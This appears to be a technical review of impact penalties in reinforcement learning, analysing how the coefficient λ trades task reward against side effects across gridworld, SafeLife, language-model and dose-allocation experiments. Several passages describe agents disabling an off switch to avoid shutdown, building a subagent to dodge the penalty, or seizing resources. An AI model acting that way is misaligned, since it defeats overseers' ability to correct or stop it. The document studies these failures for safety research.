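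*V<sub>R</sub>*(*s*) is the most task reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards. Taking action *a* leads to state *s'<sub>a</sub>*, and doing nothing leads to *s'<sub>∅</sub>*. 𝔼 averages over chance. The top of the fraction is the improvement in the agent's prospects, not counting the reward it receives at that moment. Losses count as zero, so the agent can use up a one-time opportunity without a penalty. The bottom is what the agent would lose by wasting one step.

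Suppose the best plan is worth 100 points from now on, the discount factor is 0.996 and no reward arrives on this step. Wasting a step reduces 100 to 99.6, a loss of 0.4. Taking the best step leads to a state worth about 100.4, compared with 100 after doing nothing, a gain of 0.4. The ratio of these two differences is about 1, so the penalty is about λ. It would also be about λ if the best plan were worth 100,000 points. Because the ratio compares two differences in value, changing the unit or the zero point of the task reward doesn't affect it.

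Turner tried this penalty in the gridworld with the off switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas with the original one-step penalty it did so at any λ up to 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, so a penalty of λ on each of eight steps would produce a threshold of 0.125. Turner considered it an open question whether the penalty would lead to the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

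Dividing by the agent's own ability to act makes the unit of impact one step of working as efficiently as possible, so λ becomes a price per step. If the designer makes the agent act twice as often, each action achieves half as much and each wasted step loses half as much. The ratio for each step stays near 1, but the job takes twice as many steps, so its total penalty doubles.

How well the penalty deters a catastrophe also depends on how many steps the catastrophe takes. Suppose an agent earns 0.4 points per step by ordinary work, for a total value of 100 points. It could instead spend one step seizing resources and then earn 4 points per step, for a total value of 996 points. Seizing the resources raises its prospects by 4 points, from 996 to 1,000. Wasting a step would lose it about 4 points, so dividing the gain by that loss gives a penalty of about λ, which the agent incurs once. Ordinary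 work has no penalty here, because it improves the agent's prospects no more than doing nothing does. The seizure earns 896 points more than ordinary work, so the agent avoids it only if λ is above roughly 890. If the seizure took 100 steps instead, each step would add a penalty of about λ, and a λ of about 7 would be enough. The designer therefore has to know how much the agent stands to gain from a catastrophe and how quickly it could cause one.

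Measuring impact by the agent's own reward gives no protection against ordinary side effects. The box-carrying robot's task reward does not depend on the vase, so breaking it leaves the robot's prospects unchanged. The detour involves at least as much penalized progress towards the goal as the straight route, and it earns less. The robot therefore walks through the vase at every λ at which it delivers the box. This is partly a difference of purpose, since Turner intended the penalty to stop agents from gaining power. But the agent's own reward can only measure changes that matter for that reward, and the designer added an impact penalty because the reward leaves things out.

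Stuart Armstrong described how an agent could manipulate the comparison with doing nothing, though Turner notes that another critic, Ofer, pointed out the problem first. The penalty is zero whenever an action leaves the agent's prospects the same as doing nothing would. Suppose the agent spends several steps building a second agent to do its work. It programs the second agent to hold the first back for one step before starting the task if construction finishes on time, and to start at once if construction finishes one step late. The task then starts at the same moment whether or not the first agent pauses for a step, so every step of construction has a penalty of zero. Once the second agent is finished, the first can do nothing, again with no penalty, while the second maximizes the task reward freely. More generally, Armstrong argued that an agent can undermine the penalty if it can restrict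 its own future actions as it likes, because this lets it change the value of doing nothing. Turner largely agreed and did not know of a design that removed the incentive.

### Dividing each change by its range

The designer can fix the yardstick in advance so that the agent can't move it. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) did this in *Focused Skill Discovery*, for a penalty on physical changes instead of changes in ability. They trained agents to learn skills, which are short behaviours that an agent can later combine to solve larger tasks. Each skill targets one *state variable*, such as the agent's position or whether it has picked up a certain tool, and gets a penalty if other variables end up different from how they started.

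The variables come in different units, such as squares on a map and numbers of objects, so the weight on a change in a variable that runs from 0 to *k* is set to λ/*k*. A change across the full range of any variable then has a penalty of λ, and a smaller change has a proportionally smaller one. The single number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent collects two kinds of resource and should avoid three plants, which die if it walks over them. With λ = 10, killing one plant has a penalty of 10, because the variable for that plant can only be 0 or 1. Ending up at the opposite end of the map also has a penalty of 10. The division therefore implies that the two outcomes are equally bad, although nobody chose to make them so. Colaço Carr and colleagues report that the agents learned to collect an object and then walk back to where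 they started, because this kept the penalty low.

Equal maximum prices worked well in this test. The agents received a task reward that did not mention the plants, but their real task was to gather the resources without killing any plants. Agents that had learned their skills with the penalty did this, while agents that had learned theirs without it did not. Because the real task forbade killing any plant, any sufficiently large price would have worked. A task in which the agent had to kill one plant to save something else would be a harder test of whether the prices are right.

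The penalty per unit of change depends on the range the designer assumes. If a storage room holds up to 10 crates, removing one has a penalty of λ/10. If the designer plans for a larger room and sets the range to 100, removing the same crate has a penalty of λ/100. This is the capability problem again, except that the designer, rather than the agent, increases the divisor.

The price also depends on how the designer divides the world into variables. Here each of the three plants has its own variable, and changes in several variables combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Killing one plant therefore has a penalty of 10, and killing all three has a penalty of 10 × √3, or about 17. If the designer instead used one variable that counts dead plants from 0 to 3, killing one would have a penalty of 3.3 and killing all three a penalty of 10. Both descriptions record how many plants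 are dead, but at the same λ the price of killing one plant is three times as high under the first.

Even with the ranges fixed, Colaço Carr and colleagues could not use one λ throughout. They set it to 10 for the two training methods whose reward for acquiring a skill comes from the logarithm of a probability, and to 2 for the third, whose reward comes from a distance. Dividing by the range fixes the size of the penalty, but the designer still has to decide how much it counts against a reward measured in different units.

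## Can one coefficient price different kinds of harm?

In the last experiment, the agents lost as many points for killing a plant as for ending up on the far side of the map. The coefficient λ multiplies whatever score the impact measure gives, so two changes with the same score receive the same penalty, even if people mind one of them far more. Raising λ increases both penalties equally. One coefficient can therefore penalize several kinds of harm correctly only if the measure already scores them in the right proportions.

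### The chemical plant

In the earlier chemical plant example, the oxygen reaction was slightly more productive than the poison reaction, and the system chose it at low values of λ. Suppose instead that the two reactions are equally productive. The numbers are again invented.

| Plan | Task reward | Waste, in tonnes | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
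| Reaction that releases oxygen | 100 | 10 | 95 | 50 | −500 |
| Reaction that releases poison | 100 | 2 | 99 | 90 | −20 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The poison reaction scores higher than the oxygen reaction at every λ above zero, because it earns the same and releases 8 tonnes less. At λ = 0 the two reactions score the same, and above λ = 50 the plant stands idle. Lindner and colleagues described this case. In the earlier version, low values of λ gave the right result only because the penalty was too weak to outweigh the 4 extra points from the oxygen reaction.

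The designer can fix the problem by giving each kind of waste its own weight. If a tonne of oxygen has weight *w*<sub>o</sub> and a tonne of poison has weight *w*<sub>p</sub>, the penalties are 10λ*w*<sub>o</sub> for the oxygen reaction and 2λ*w*<sub>p</sub> for the poison reaction. For any positive λ, the system chooses the oxygen reaction when *w*<sub>p</sub> is more than five times *w*<sub>o</sub>. If *w*<sub>o</sub> = 1, *w*<sub>p</sub> = 20 and λ = 1, the oxygen reaction scores 90 and the poison reaction 60.

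The ratio of the two weights is also an exchange rate, which sets how many tonnes of oxygen the system will release to avoid releasing one tonne of poison. This ratio is easy to choose, because oxygen is harmless and any large value will do. Suppose instead that the oxygen reaction is unavailable, and the only alternative to releasing 2 tonnes of poison is an equally productive reaction that releases 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a tonne of poison has 10 times the weight of a tonne of carbon dioxide, the system releases the poison. If it has 20 times the weight, the system releases the carbon dioxide. A chemist can measure the masses and the toxicity, but someone still has to decide how much warming to accept to keep 2 tonnes of poison out of the river.

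### The weights inside the measure

Relative reachability and AUP do not weigh waste, but they have weights as well. Lindner and colleagues write both as special cases of one formula, the *value difference*:

$$d_{VD} = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(\text{baseline}) - V_x(\text{current})\big)$$

Here *x* runs over a list of goals, and *V<sub>x</sub>* is how well the agent could do at goal *x* from a given state. The function *f* turns each difference into a penalty, and *w<sub>x</sub>* is the weight on goal *x*. If *f* passes losses through unchanged, the agent loses λ*w<sub>x</sub>* points of task reward for each point of ability it loses at goal *x*.

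In relative reachability, each state is a goal with a weight of one divided by the number of states, and *f* counts only losses. In AUP, *f* is the absolute value, so it counts gains too. Lindner and colleagues give each AUP goal a weight of one divided by the number of goals, while Naiff and Goel instead include the division by SCALE in the weights. Both versions of AUP give all goals the same weight.

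With equal weights, the relative penalties for different harms depend on which goals the designer lists. Suppose an AUP agent has four auxiliary goals: keeping a vase intact and making three kinds of widget on the same machine. Breaking the vase lowers the vase goal by 20 points, and breaking the machine lowers each widget goal by 20. With weights of 1/4, breaking the vase has an impact of 5 and breaking the machine has an impact of 15. If the designer adds six more kinds of widget made on that machine, the weights become 1/10 and the impacts become 2 and 18. Without anyone having decided that it should, breaking the machine now counts nine times as much as breaking the vase instead of three times.

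The list of states has the same effect in relative reachability. Suppose a room contains a vase, whole or broken, and a box that can stand in either of two places. Breaking the vase makes half the states unreachable, and so does gluing the box to the floor. If the designer instead divides the same floor into ten squares, breaking the vase still makes half the states unreachable, but gluing the box makes nine tenths of them unreachable, so its penalty is almost twice as large.

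A goal missing from the list of auxiliary goals has a weight of zero. In a comment on TurnTrout's post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, one reader imagined an agent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. If the auxiliary goals depend only on how people behave, the killing doesn't affect how well they are satisfied.

Turner and colleagues suggested taking the auxiliary goals from related tasks. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, and later give it a more ambitious task with the earlier jobs as auxiliary goals. The agent would then lose reward for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, in proportion to how much each matters for the earlier jobs. This is much less work than writing a separate penalty for every possible accident. But if none of the earlier jobs depended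 on the river next to the factory, the agent would lose no reward for polluting it.

Lindner and colleagues agree that a designer can use the goals to express how much different side effects matter. But the goals then have to give sensible values in every state the agent might bring about, and a designer can get them wrong as easily as the task reward. They regard how to specify these values as an open problem.

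### Changes for the better

The function *f* also determines how to count improvements. Suppose the machine in the last example is already broken and the agent repairs it, so that each of the three original widget goals rises by 20 points. Under AUP, the repair has an impact of 15, the same as breaking the machine. Another reader of the post asked why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it.

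Turner and colleagues argue that a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from evading shutdown. In their experiments, a version of AUP that penalizes only losses did as well as the full version in four of five gridworlds but disabled the off switch in the fifth.

In a comment on the post, Krakovna wrote that an agent penalized for gains might settle for a worse solution than safety requires. She noted that the off switch in such a gridworld could represent a supervisor's instruction, which the agent should obey, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The agent gets the same penalty for disabling the switch in both cases, and the gridworld contains no information that distinguishes them. A designer could give gains a smaller weight than losses, but this would reduce the penalties for resisting shutdown and for repairing a machine by the same proportion.

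Naiff and Goel argue that impact and value are different and that AUP treats them as the same. They propose that the agent should avoid high-impact actions whose value is low or very uncertain. For example, it should not restrain someone merely because it thinks they might commit a crime. A large change that is clearly good would then be acceptable. But to apply this rule, the agent must estimate value as well as measure impact, and an impact penalty was supposed to make estimating value unnecessary.

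### Independence, safety and usefulness

An example from Stuart Armstrong, which Krakovna described on AXRP (2021), shows the difficulty. A bucket of water stands beside a swimming pool, and a robot might knock it into the pool on its way past. The spill matters only if the bucket holds some special kind of water.

Suppose the robot has no other route, earns 2 points for getting past, and causes 1 unit of measured impact by spilling the bucket. The robot spills the water when λ is below 2 and refuses to pass when λ is above 2, whether the water is special or ordinary. For the robot to spill the ordinary water but not the special water, the measure has to depend on what the owner cares about. Krakovna was unsure about this particular example but thought the general point was right.

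Rohin Shah, the lead author of the study about Alice and her vase, had made this point in the comments on TurnTrout's post. He thought it hard for an impact measure to meet three conditions together:

- **Objectivity:** the measure does not depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- **Non-trivialness:** the AI can still do some useful things.

It is easy to get any two of value independence, safety and usefulness. An agent with no penalty is useful and independent of values, but unsafe. An agent that knew exactly what people want would be safe and useful, but its impact measure would depend entirely on their values. Shah's example of a safe, value-independent agent that isn't useful is one that receives a penalty of 1.01 for every action. It can earn at most 1 point from its task, so it never does anything. He noted that this penalty met all but one of the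 criteria Turner had proposed for a good impact measure, because none of them required the agent to be useful.

Shah presented the conflict as a belief he had not proved. Krakovna went a little further on AXRP, saying that a measure that is both independent of values and useful is probably impossible. Turner partly agreed, accepting Shah's three conditions without accepting that they conflict. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that he no longer thought his own list of criteria was the right guide, and that Shah's three were about right.

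AUP reflects people's values to some extent, because it discourages actions that would lead them to switch the agent off. But this protects only against harms that people would notice and could still stop. The more the designer relies on this protection, the less independent of values the measure is.

### How far random goals can go

The best argument that there is no conflict is that the agent may be able to protect what people value without knowing what it is. Turner and colleagues start from everyday cases in which seemingly unrelated goals are linked. For example, if you go hiking, you can't get to the airport as quickly. If such links are common, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve some goals will probably preserve its ability to achieve the right one.

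Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the abilities were unrelated, they would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". Five were enough in their gridworlds, and they took this as evidence that the abilities are correlated.

A simplified calculation suggests why so few random goals are needed in a small world. Suppose a room has 12 free squares, and an agent and a crate each occupy one, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 possible arrangements. A random goal gives each arrangement a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent goes straight to the arrangement with the highest number and stays there. If we ignore the time this takes, the agent's average score is the average highest of *N* random numbers, *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.992 for 132 arrangements. If the agent pushes the crate into a corner for good, only the 11 arrangements with the crate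 in that corner remain, and the average falls to 0.917, a loss of about 7.6 percent of the agent's ability. The agent does worse on any goal whose best arrangement is not among those 11, so a single random goal shows a loss 92 percent of the time.

If the room also has ten lamps that the agent can switch on and off, each lamp doubles the number of arrangements, giving 135,168 before the push and 11,264 after it. The average best score falls from 0.99999 to 0.99991, a loss of about 0.008 percent. The crate is as stuck as before, but the loss is about 900 times smaller than without the lamps, because with so many arrangements left an agent can almost always find one that scores nearly as well. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for the push would be about 0.00005 points. Each extra step in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds reduced the goal reward by about 0.004 points, so the penalty would no longer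 justify even one extra step to avoid the push.

The calculation exaggerates the problem, because a real agent needs time to reach a distant arrangement and would often settle for a good one nearby. Lindner and colleagues mention later work that extended AUP to more complex environments, so large worlds do not rule the method out. A designer could define the random goals over a few broad features of the room and leave out the lamps. That would raise the loss again, but the designer would then be deciding that the crate matters and the lamps do not.

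Even where random goals protect the crate, they don't help decide how heavily to penalize one harm relative to another. Suppose the oxygen reaction and the poison reaction removed the same number of possible arrangements. Random goals would on average give them the same penalty, because swapping the labels "oxygen" and "poison" doesn't change how the numbers are drawn. Poison would get a larger penalty only through its further effects, for instance if it killed workers whom the agent needed for many goals. That may happen often, but the size of the penalty would then reflect how useful the workers were to the agent.

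The five-goal result does not test this, because each gridworld contained only one side effect and no agent had to choose between two different harms. The result is good evidence that a few random goals can discourage an agent from closing off options in a small world, but it is no evidence that they would correctly rank harms to a vase, a river and a person.

### Asking people for the weights

Krakovna did not think it was important for an impact measure to be independent of values. People's preferences could enter through the features the measure uses, the weights on the agent's options, or both. She was unsure whether learning these preferences would be easier than learning human values in general, but she saw an advantage in giving low impact its own term in the reward, which people might find easier to understand.

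Naiff and Goel give several reasons to expect impact to be easier to specify than human values. The measure has to be accurate only for small impacts, since large ones just need a high score. If it overestimates some impacts, the agent becomes less useful but not more dangerous. The measure can also use rough stand-ins for what people care about. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so much else that a measure should count it as a large impact. People may also agree more about impact than about value. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a large change, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good.

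When people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest score that anyone gives. Suppose Alice gives a broken vase a score of 4 and a scratched table 1, while her flatmate gives them 0 and 3. The robot would use 4 for the vase and 3 for the table, and nobody would have to decide who is right. But adding people can only make the robot more cautious, and with enough people, someone would give almost any action a high score. The rule also assumes that Alice and her flatmate use the same units. If Alice doubled all her scores without changing her mind about anything, the vase would count for 8 and the table would still count for 3.

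The agreement that Naiff and Goel expect is also mostly about large changes. Both flatmates would probably call a house fire a large impact, and an agent with almost any λ should avoid starting one. An exchange rate matters most in smaller cases, such as whether to scratch the table to save the vase, and the flatmates disagree about those.

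## What happens in experiments when the coefficient is changed?

The acceptance rule implies two predictions that experiments can test. When λ rises, the agent should switch only to plans with less measured impact. Each further cut in impact should also lose more task reward per unit than the one before, because the agent first makes the cuts that lose the least reward per unit. Both predictions assume that the agent always finds the best plan, but agents in experiments learn by trial and error, and researchers usually evaluate their side effects with a different measure from the one in the penalty.

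### Five small gridworlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each built around one mistake the agent could make. Three are the worlds with the crate, the off switch and the vase on the belt. In the fourth, the agent can bump into a person pacing back and forth, and in the fifth, it can stop a pallet from reaching a person. In each trial, the researchers trained the agent for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps and recorded whether it finished its job and whether it made the mistake. They repeated this while varying λ, the discount factor and the number of auxiliary goals.

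The agent went around the crate at the default λ of 0.67 but not at small values. Turner and colleagues concluded that designers can apparently lower λ until the agent becomes effective, with less risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough. The crate world suits this procedure because the detour is short and there is only one side effect to avoid.

The score for each λ also depends on the grading, which gave 1 point for finishing the job and deducted 2 for the side effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that at a low λ the agent always finishes but ruins the crate in 40 percent of trials, and at a high λ it finishes cleanly in half the trials and stays put in the rest. The low λ averages 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 points and the high λ averages 0.5. If the researchers had deducted only 1 point for the side effect, the low λ would average 0.6 and score higher than the high λ.

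In the world with the off switch, an agent that disables the switch to reach the goal scores −1, and one that accepts shutdown scores 0. If the deduction for a side effect were 0.5 instead of 2, disabling the switch would score 0.5, which is higher than accepting shutdown. Which λ counts as best therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgement that a side effect should count twice as much as completing the task.

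Turner and colleagues also changed the design of the penalty while holding λ fixed. The table lists the worlds in which each version failed to get the best outcome.

| Version of the penalty | λ | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Crate, person, off switch |
| AUP, simulating several steps ahead | 0.67 | None |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | 0.67 | Off switch |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | 0.67 | Off switch, pallet |
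| AUP with an inaction baseline | 0.67 | Vase |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | 0.67 | Off switch |
| Relative reachability | 0.2 | Off switch, vase |

Raising λ would not repair all of these failures. The version that penalizes only losses gives evading shutdown a penalty of zero, which stays zero at any λ. With the inaction baseline, a higher λ strengthens the agent's incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability at only one value of λ, but they expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

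### A penalty for every changed cell

Small gridworlds have a few dozen states, so an agent can learn the value of each one separately. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and adds or removes living cells. It earns 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes and 3 points for each new cell it creates in a marked area. The reward does not depend on the green patterns nearby, but a careless agent can make them collapse or spread.

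The agent lost λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting state, and got λ points back if it restored the cell. Cells containing the agent or its goals did not count. At λ = 1, ignoring discounting, the agent breaks even if it disturbs one other cell for each red cell it removes, or three for each new cell it creates. Wainwright and Eckersley raised λ slowly to its final value during training. They graded the agents with a separate measure, which compares the final positions of the green cells with the positions they would have had without the agent.

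On levels where nothing moves unless the agent acts, λ = 1 seemed to give a good trade-off, although the agents still did a lot of damage. At larger values, the agents tended towards inaction and never completed their goals. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that no single penalty was unambiguously best.

On other levels, "spawners" keep creating yellow cells at random. A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for these cells too, so agents learned to destroy them, and they did more damage to the yellow patterns than agents with no penalty. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even mild penalties almost completely stopped it from doing so and did not reduce the damage. The penalty failed to reduce harm because the starting-state baseline also counted changes that the agent did not cause.

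*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a later report from Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, describes a sweep of λ on three SafeLife tasks. In the task of removing red cells, changing λ made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, the agents quickly stopped earning reward, and soon afterwards their side effects fell almost to zero. No value of λ made the agents both useful and safe.

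The factory agent in case 1 had the same problem because of where its three plans lay. Trained agents can also miss a good plan because they never learn it, so safe and useful behaviour may have been possible in SafeLife despite that result.

Weights & Biases combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score} = 75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

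Length is the number of steps the agent takes, up to 1,000. If reward and side effects are both measured as fractions of their maximums, each percentage point of side effects cancels 2.67 percentage points of reward. An agent that completes the whole task but disturbs half the patterns therefore scores below zero, even if it finishes quickly. An agent that does nothing scores zero. When the task was to create new patterns, every agent in the sweep scored below zero.

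The conclusion depends on multiplying side effects by 200 in the score. An agent with a reward of 0.5 and side effects of 0.2 that uses all 1,000 steps scores 37.5 − 40 = −2.5, so it looks worse than useless. With a multiplier of 20, it would score 33.5. The best λ in the sweep is therefore best only under a second exchange rate, which the designers had already chosen.

### A sweep with AUP

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, so they could not learn about each state separately or use 30 random goals. Instead, they let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to learn how well it could do at this goal, and for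 3.9 million steps on its real task while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to its final value.

The penalty was λ times the average change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. It was not divided by total ability, so these values of λ are not comparable with the 0.67 used in the small gridworlds. The table shows the results of varying λ on an easy task of creating patterns. The last column gives the task reward lost per unit of side effects avoided, compared with the row above. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

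| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score | Reward lost per unit avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 9.4 |

Side effects fell every time λ rose, which matches the first prediction. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 nearly halved them and lost only about 1 point of reward for each pattern saved. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lost about 63 points per pattern saved, which is twice the reward for the whole task.

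The second prediction fails, because the last column should keep rising but falls after λ = 0.5. A designer could do better than λ = 0.5 by running the agent with λ = 0.1 in 45 percent of episodes and leaving it switched off in the others. The average side-effect score would be the same 0.99, and the average reward would be 14.0 instead of 12.1. The difference may be partly noise, but no such improvement would be possible if the agent perfectly maximized reward minus λ times this score. These agents were penalized for changes in their own abilities, while the researchers scored damage to green cells, and the agents were still learning.

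The best-looking value, 0.1, was also the smallest one tried, so the sweep doesn't show how far λ could fall before the side effects returned.

Turner and colleagues chose their settings on this one easy task and then used them on three others. The same λ had different effects:

| Task | Task reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy | Slightly higher | 28% |
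| Removing patterns, easy | About equal | About 75% |
| Creating patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creating patterns with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The first row gives 28 percent, while the sweep gives about 52 percent for the same task and the same final λ. Small differences between settings in these experiments therefore mean little.

In the task with spawners, the agent earned more reward and caused fewer side effects, so there was no trade-off between the two. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to necessarily reduce performance. Turner and colleagues pointed out that this may hold for optimal agents but not for agents that are still learning. They suggested that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster by giving it extra guidance.

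Changing the number of auxiliary goals could matter as much as changing λ. With λ = 0.1, the agent still earned 29.6 with two goals, but only 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. The penalty is averaged over the goals, so adding goals should not in principle make it stricter. The result surprised Turner and colleagues because adding goals in the small gridworlds had reduced side effects without hurting task performance.

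### One weight for several tasks

A penalty weight that works on some tasks can fail on another. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) used a weight of 0.3 for the ordinary SafeLife penalty on four tasks. In three of them, the penalized agent did about as well as the paper's own method. In the fourth, where the agent had to remove patterns from a grid that changes by itself, it caused almost no side effects because it did almost nothing, and it failed to solve the task.

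Miret and colleagues' own method trains a second agent whose only goal is to avoid side effects. The main agent then, in effect, loses more reward the further its choice of actions differs from the cautious agent's. A cautious agent trained on one task could guide the main agent on another without further training, but a weight called β still sets how much the main agent has to imitate the cautious one. Miret and colleagues used β = 0.01 when they trained both agents together and 0.005 when they reused a cautious agent.

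They reported that the results depended strongly on these weights and that the trade-offs were not linear. They chose which settings to report by judging for themselves which agents were both capable and safe. They proposed instead publishing the whole curve of achievable combinations of task reward and side effects, so that readers could see the trade-off at each weight. People with different views about side effects could then use the same experiment, though each would still have to choose a point on the curve.

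### Choosing the highest weight that still gets the job done

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), replaced the penalty with a bonus. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns a bonus, multiplied by a weight β, for still being able to complete random future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the world. To avoid rewarding the agent for meddling, they gave credit for a future task only to the extent that an agent that had done nothing so far could also complete it. In worlds without chance events, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

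The researchers tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000. For agents that calculated the bonus exactly, they kept the highest value at which the agent still earned full reward on its task. For agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network, they lowered the requirement to 90 percent of full reward.

The exact version caused no side effects in a world with a vase, a world with a box, or a puzzle with two boxes to push. In the same three environments, the estimated version averaged 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 side effects per episode, while an agent without the bonus caused one, one and two. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, the estimated version averaged 1.04, compared with 3 for the agent without the bonus.

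This rule for choosing β is clear and easy to apply, but it puts the task first whatever the damage. In the living room, the highest λ at which the robot still delivers the box is just under 4, and the vase survives. If a wall blocks the detour, the highest such λ is just under 1.2, and the robot breaks the vase. The rule lowers the coefficient until the job gets done, so the value it finds reflects how hard the job is and not how much the vase matters. (Rules that fix how much task reward an agent may lose come up in the next section.)

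A high weight also magnifies any mistake in the measure. In the sushi world, an agent with the bonus but without the comparison to doing nothing took the sushi off the belt in every episode, because some future tasks would be impossible once it was eaten. An agent with no bonus left the sushi on the belt.

### How much a wrong penalty matters

Designers can only estimate λ, so it helps to know how much an error would matter. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) studies penalties based on a distance between states and proves that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In SafeLife, for example, if the agent loses λ points for changing a cell and gets them back for restoring it, the total penalty over an episode, ignoring discounting, is λ times the number of cells that differ at the end.

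With such a penalty, the agent can't lower the total by making a large change in many small steps, as it could when SCALE grew with its abilities. But the penalty doesn't cover temporary harm, so a robot that blocks a fire exit all afternoon and clears it before the episode ends would not be penalized.

Griffin and colleagues also proved the exact conditions under which a wrongly specified penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and bounded the error when the policy does change. They reported that the penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while letting the agents complete their tasks.

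If the penalty for every plan is within *e* points of the right one, the agent can overrate the plan it chooses by at most *e* points and underrate the best plan by at most *e* points. Its choice is therefore at most 2*e* points worse than the best plan.

With λ set to 0.4, the robot in the living room takes the straight route and breaks the vase. If the right λ is 0.6, the penalty for that route is off by 1 point, so the loss can be at most 2 points. The actual loss is 0.4 points, because the straight route is worth 3 points and the detour 3.4. If the right λ is 3, the straight route is worth −9 points and the detour 1, so the same setting loses 10 points. A small error in λ therefore does little damage by the designer's own standards, even when it changes what the robot does. The designer still needs a rough idea of the right λ to know whether the error is small.

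### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent experiments have moved from grids to large language models, and mostly penalize harms the designers named in advance rather than impact in general. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents that issue a sequence of commands, for example to administer a computer. Fixed rules check each action and subtract a penalty for a bad one, such as a destructive file deletion. The agent earns a separate reward for completing the task and a small credit for actions that meet a requirement, such as checking a condition before proceeding.

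On a benchmark of real command-line tasks, a small model trained only on task success averaged 3.71 violations per episode. When trained with the penalties, it averaged 0.66, and it had not simply become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4. Task success was 12.2 percent without the penalties and 9.7 percent with them, a gap smaller than the variation between the five training runs. The penalties can therefore reduce a named harm, but the experiment is only weak evidence of how much task reward a capable agent would lose. As Li and Shi acknowledge, this model rarely solved the tasks, so it had little reward to lose.

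In another experiment, a larger model was trained to prove mathematical theorems. In one condition the penalty was the only signal: the model was penalized for each step that produced an error and received nothing for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the surest way to avoid errors is not to attempt a proof. In this report's notation, the task reward *u* is zero for every plan, so the best plan under *u* − λ*I* is the one with the least impact at any λ above zero. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse in only one run out of three.

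A penalty can also dominate training when there is a task reward, if the agent never earns it. Many training methods for language models compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail, and one of them also commits two violations. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and −2λ. Many methods then divide each attempt's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The results are 0.58 for each clean attempt and −1.73 for the other, whether λ is 0.01 or 100. The coefficient does not work as an exchange rate while every attempt fails, because the scores differ only by the penalty. It starts to matter again once some attempts succeed.

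### Toxic events and correct doses

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a penalty weight that people can interpret. In a phase I cancer trial, doctors give small groups of patients different doses of a new drug to find the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. Yuan trained a system on simulated trials to decide after each group whether to raise, lower or keep the dose. A fixed statistical rule picks the final dose. The system earns 1 point if that dose is right, loses 1 point if it is wrong, and loses λ points for each toxic event serious enough to limit the dose.

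Yuan compared λ = 0.05 with λ = 0 at two learning rates (the learning rate sets how large a step the system takes in each update). Each row is an average over five training runs.

| Learning rate | λ | Correct dose selected | Toxic events per trial | Patients on an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 56.1% | 6.51 | 17.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 59.5% | 9.77 | 35.8% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05 | 56.8% | 6.97 | 19.1% |
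| 0.00003 | 0 | 60.5% | 9.06 | 31.6% |

With the penalty set by λ, each toxic event loses 0.05 points and changing a wrong selection to a right one gains 2, so the system should accept up to 40 more toxic events for one more correct selection. At the first learning rate, removing the penalty added 3.26 toxic events per trial and raised the chance of a correct selection by 3.4 percentage points, or about 96 toxic events for each additional correct selection. At the second learning rate, the figure was about 56.

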